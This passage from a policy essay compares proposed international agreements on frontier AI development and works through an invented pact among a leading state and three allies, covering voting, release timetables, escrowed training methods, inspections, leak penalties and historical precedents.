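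*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership without the United States. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and resources but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. They would contribute money, chips, data or people, and could receive rights to use the models in proportion to what they contribute. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

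Cost is the biggest obstacle. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They argue that the partners don't need to match American spending, because DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came close to the frontier with much less. Even a project that fell short would leave its members with better data and more skilled staff. But the partners would still need American chips, so Washington could slow them down.

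The bridge powers' plan is also a weak way to slow a race, because it would add a developer at the frontier and its members would not promise to hold back. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would push other developers to behave better, since they all compete for the same researchers.

One proposed precedent is Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its members shared ownership of a working system instead of being given the technology. An American company, Comsat, held 61% at first. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, each member's share was based on its use of the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network, Intersputnik.

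### Designs that include both the United States and China

The joint US-China laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, each suited to one country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, so that neither could run far more copies than the other. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%. If the same shares applied to running models, an equal split would give each country 45%, and the United States would have to give up 40% of its computing power for running models.

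The laboratory is supposed to remove the temptation to hide a better model. With both governments' AI investment, it would hire the best researchers and own the most chips, so a secret project would struggle to overtake it. This protection weakens as better methods reduce the number of chips a secret project needs.

Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage. Goldstein and Salib reply that leaks between the two countries would be useful, since the aim is for both to advance together. That is a good answer as long as both countries stay in the joint laboratory. But researchers could take what they learned to a secret project at home, and the proposal includes no inspections to find such a project and no terms for leaving the joint one.

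MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China stop most frontier development. The two countries would run an executive council and try to bring in every other country. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, but people could keep using existing models.

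Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. If each H100 performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the ban's limit.

Members in this design mostly share the use of existing AI. MIRI suggests offering them access to supervised computing clusters for beneficial work, along with technical help for poorer countries. It argues that a country outside the agreement could hardly build superintelligence without advanced chips, which the members would control. Members could also demand inspections within 24 hours. If they found a forbidden project, they could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, then seize or disable its hardware.

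Better methods are harder to control than chips. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold each year, a legal training run of 10²⁴ calculations could in a year match one that takes 6 × 10²⁴ today, which is more than R1 used. The agreement would therefore also restrict research, and a technical body could quickly tighten the limits unless the council objected. MIRI's researchers concede that their plan would end the American lead, delay useful technology and expose some secrets, and that governments currently lack the will to adopt it.

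The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under its "Plan A", frontier companies would also publish their training methods and let others use their models, but keep the weights secret (*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*). A company has less reason to race for a new method if its rivals will see it immediately. But publication would help secret projects too, so the plan depends on governments knowing where the chips are.

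The deal also depends on a threat to both countries' new data centres. China would build its centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips to keep them from the other.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, when the two governments disagree about a risky method, their presidents bargain and threaten each other by phone. Radar can show that missiles are coming, but experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous. A co-author of the plan replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose better rules.

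Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* raises a political problem that also affects the joint laboratory. China would want access to American methods and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make.

| Design | Who belongs | What they share | What members give | How they find cheating | What happens when a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
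| Chips for Peace | The US, its allies and most willing states | Access, computing capacity, training, cash | Safety laws and export controls | Inspections, peer review, intelligence | It loses new chips and software but may keep what it has |
| Belfield's partnership | The US, allied democracies and companies | Access or licensed weights | Money, chips, energy, staff | Chip register and audits | It loses future models and perhaps chips |
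| Bridge powers | Middle-sized AI countries | Models and research | Money, chips, data, people | Founders would decide | Founders would decide |
| Joint laboratory | The US and China | One base model and equal computing to run it | Researchers and public investment | No inspections proposed | No terms proposed |
| MIRI's agreement | The US and China, then everyone | Existing AI and supervised computing | A halt to larger training runs and some research | Chip tracking, inspectors, whistleblowers | It has 12 months to help disable its large clusters, and still faces sanctions or sabotage if it races |
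| Plan A | The US and China, then everyone | Training methods and access | Openness, and data centres within the rival's reach | Public research records and declared chips | Both countries destroy the exposed chips |

In the designs led by the United States, the penalties fall mainly on followers. O'Keefe mentions procedures to restrain the most powerful members but does not describe any. A workable pact would also need a way to respond when the leader breaks its promises.

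### A pact between a leader and three allies

The following pact is an invented example. The leader has 120,000 AI chips and the best models. The chip ally makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. The testing ally has a strong public institute for evaluating AI. The small ally has few chips and mainly wants to protect its hospitals and power grid.

The leader has 40 votes, the chip ally 25, the testing ally 20 and the small ally 15. A decision needs 60, so the leader must persuade at least one of the two larger allies. A member accused of breaking the rules can't vote on its own case. The others decide by a majority of their votes, and that majority must include at least two countries.

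Suppose one of the leader's companies trains a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The pact sets a fixed timetable:

1. Within 7 days, the leader tells its allies what the model can do, but not how the company built it.
2. Over the next 30 days, testers from all four countries examine the model on the leader's computers. They assess whether it could help attackers, whether it would speed up work on a stronger model, and how much harm a leak would do.
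3. By day 45, the members vote on what to release and in what form.
4. On day 60, the allies receive access, and the leader may start using the model to develop its successor.
5. After 24 months, the leader gives the allies the training method.

The testers find that the model could help attackers, so the members give hospitals and power companies access first and delay general access until the company improves its safeguards. The members share the testers' safety findings immediately. If they had failed to agree by day 45, the allies would have received access on standard terms, so the leader can't block a release by stalling. The leader can always refuse to share weights.

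The allies promise not to train models above a computing limit without the others' approval. They also meet a common security standard and pay for joint safety research in proportion to their votes. The leader's main duty, apart from sharing, is to wait 60 days before using a new model to build a better one, because the pact would otherwise do nothing to slow the leader.

All four countries register their chips and report every three months how they used them, and inspectors from the other members check a random sample. The members revise the computing limit every six months. If methods improve sixfold a year, the members must divide the limit by about 2.4 each time just to keep the same level of capability out of reach.

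An ally that breaks a rule gets 14 days to fix the problem. If it doesn't, it loses access to the newest model for three months, then all access and chip deliveries, and finally its membership.

Punishing the leader is harder, so when it announces an advance, it deposits an encrypted copy of the training method in escrow. Each ally holds one part of the key, and any two parts together open the file. If two allies vote that the leader has broken its promise to share, they can open it early.

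Splitting the key also protects the method from thieves. Suppose each of three allies has an independent 5% chance each year of having whatever it holds stolen. If each held a complete copy, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 14%. With the split key, a thief would need two parts as well as the file, and the chance of two parts being stolen is about 0.7%. But two allies could agree to open the file without good reason. The leader might also deposit a false or incomplete method, so testers would have to use it to train a small model in a sealed facility.

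The scheduled transfers and the escrow both follow from Stafford and Trager's argument that a leader has more reason to keep sharing if its partners could compete again. But a real government might refuse both, because they give the allies knowledge that the leader can never take back.

### When a member leaks

In the fifth month, thieves steal passwords from the small ally's health ministry. They use its accounts to collect the model's answers and train their own model on them. The leader notices the unusual traffic and suspends the accounts that day. The thieves keep the answers they already have but get no more.

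The small ally must report the theft within 72 hours of discovering it. If it does, it waits an extra 3 months for the next model. If it hides the theft and the others find out, it waits an extra 24 months. An ally that cares only about the expected delay will report when it thinks the chance of discovery is above 3/24, or 12.5%. A harsh penalty for honest reporting would make hiding more attractive. The ally's hospitals can still use an older model while the members investigate.

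Penalties for a company or ministry that violates the pact can be severe without breaking up the alliance. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. In the 1980s a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, broke the rules by selling the Soviet Union machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Congress banned the company's products from the United States for three years, but Japan remained in CoCom.

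The outcome would be worse if the testing ally had held the weights and lost them. The members could warn likely victims and repair vulnerable software, but they could not get the model back. Until that ally improved its security, they would also have to give it access to models without giving it the weights.

### When the leader withholds a model

In the fourteenth month, the leader secretly starts training a stronger model. The quarterly report shows that the leader's declared work accounts for only 90,000 of its 120,000 chips.

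The allies must work out what the other 30,000 chips could be used for. If training a frontier model takes as much computing as 720,000 chips can do in a month, 30,000 chips would need 24 months, which would give the allies plenty of time to investigate. A method that cuts the computing tenfold would shorten the training to 2.4 months, so it could start and finish between two reports. The allies would then have to rely on whistleblowers or spies.

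The leader says the chips are doing secret military work. It has 14 days to let inspectors confirm that the chips are not training a frontier model. If it refuses, two allies can open the escrow and receive the older methods early. The escrow will not contain the hidden model's method, because the leader never announced it. The allies can then compete better but still lack the model they wanted.

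The chip ally can also stop delivering machines, though the leader's existing chips would keep working for years. Belfield points out that America's East Asian allies rely on it for protection from China. Allies that depend on the leader in this way might choose not to confront it over a hidden model.

The pact lets a leader postpone a release by 60 days for safety reasons, provided that it stops using the model itself. The same condition applies if it suspends access in an emergency, as the United States did in June 2026. The condition matters because a leader that keeps using a model it considers too dangerous for its allies may just be protecting its advantage.

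### Joining and leaving

A rival with its own frontier models might ask to join in the pact's twentieth month. O'Keefe leaves open whether China should be a member of Chips for Peace, but warns that the alliance would be seriously weakened if China were outside it and built its own advanced chip industry. Belfield would keep China out, but suggests showing it redacted risk assessments and evidence that the allies were not hiding a large training run.

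Admitting a rival in stages is a compromise. The rival first exchanges incident reports and testing procedures with the members. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a similar exchange on a short list of technical problems, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable models. Next, the rival and the leader accept a limit on new training runs and let each other check compliance. The rival receives access to new models only after a year of successful checks, and it gets no part of the escrow key.

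In the first stage, the allies agreed to hold back while the leader continued. In the second, a rival with comparable models will probably demand that the leader hold back too. Research that Hatz cites suggests that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. A leader that still expects to win the race may prefer to keep the rival out of the pact.

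All four governments must approve each new member, just as all NATO members must. This stops the allies from admitting the rival against the leader's wishes, but it also lets one member delay an application to win something unrelated. Sweden waited almost two years to join NATO, largely because Turkey and Hungary objected.

Members can join a pact quickly when they promise little. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January.

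States can also sort outsiders into groups instead of choosing between full membership and exclusion. The Biden administration tried this in January 2025 with a rule on exports of AI chips and the storage of advanced model weights. The rule divided the world into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply, so there is no record of how well such a system works.

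A member leaving the example pact must give 12 months' notice. During that year it receives no new methods but must still obey the computing limit and admit inspectors. It must also delete any weights it holds, although nobody can prove it kept no copy. If the leader leaves, the allies may open the escrow that day. MIRI's agreement is much stricter, since a state that left could still face sabotage if it raced towards superintelligence. Allies would be unlikely to accept such a threat from one another.

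### What governments have already tried

| Part of the pact | Closest precedent | What remains untried |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an advance | Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have agreed to announce long-range missile tests at least 24 hours ahead | Announcing a secret AI discovery |
| Joint risk review | American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together in 2024 | Giving foreign testers power to delay a release |
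| Access for allies | Organisations in more than 15 countries used Anthropic's Mythos | A right to access that the leader cannot suspend alone |
| Shared costs and votes | Intelsat, and the European physics laboratory CERN | Sharing control of a frontier model |
| Inspections | International inspectors check nuclear sites | Checking what a foreign data centre has trained |
| Penalties for an ally | The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme | Removing an ally that already holds weights |
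| Penalties for the leader | None that is close | Putting training methods in escrow |

Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme shows that expelling a member can hurt the others too. Turkey had helped pay for the jet and made hundreds of its parts. In July 2019 it began receiving a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared that the system would collect information about the F-35, so they expelled Turkey and refused to deliver the jets. The Pentagon expected to spend more than $500 million to move the work to other suppliers. The United States could withhold the jets, but an expelled ally that already had a model's weights could still copy them.

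Allies could start with notice and joint testing, which have precedents and give away little. They could try the escrow with an outdated method, so a theft or unjustified opening would do little harm. Neither trial would show whether a leader would obey the rules when it had a large advantage to protect.
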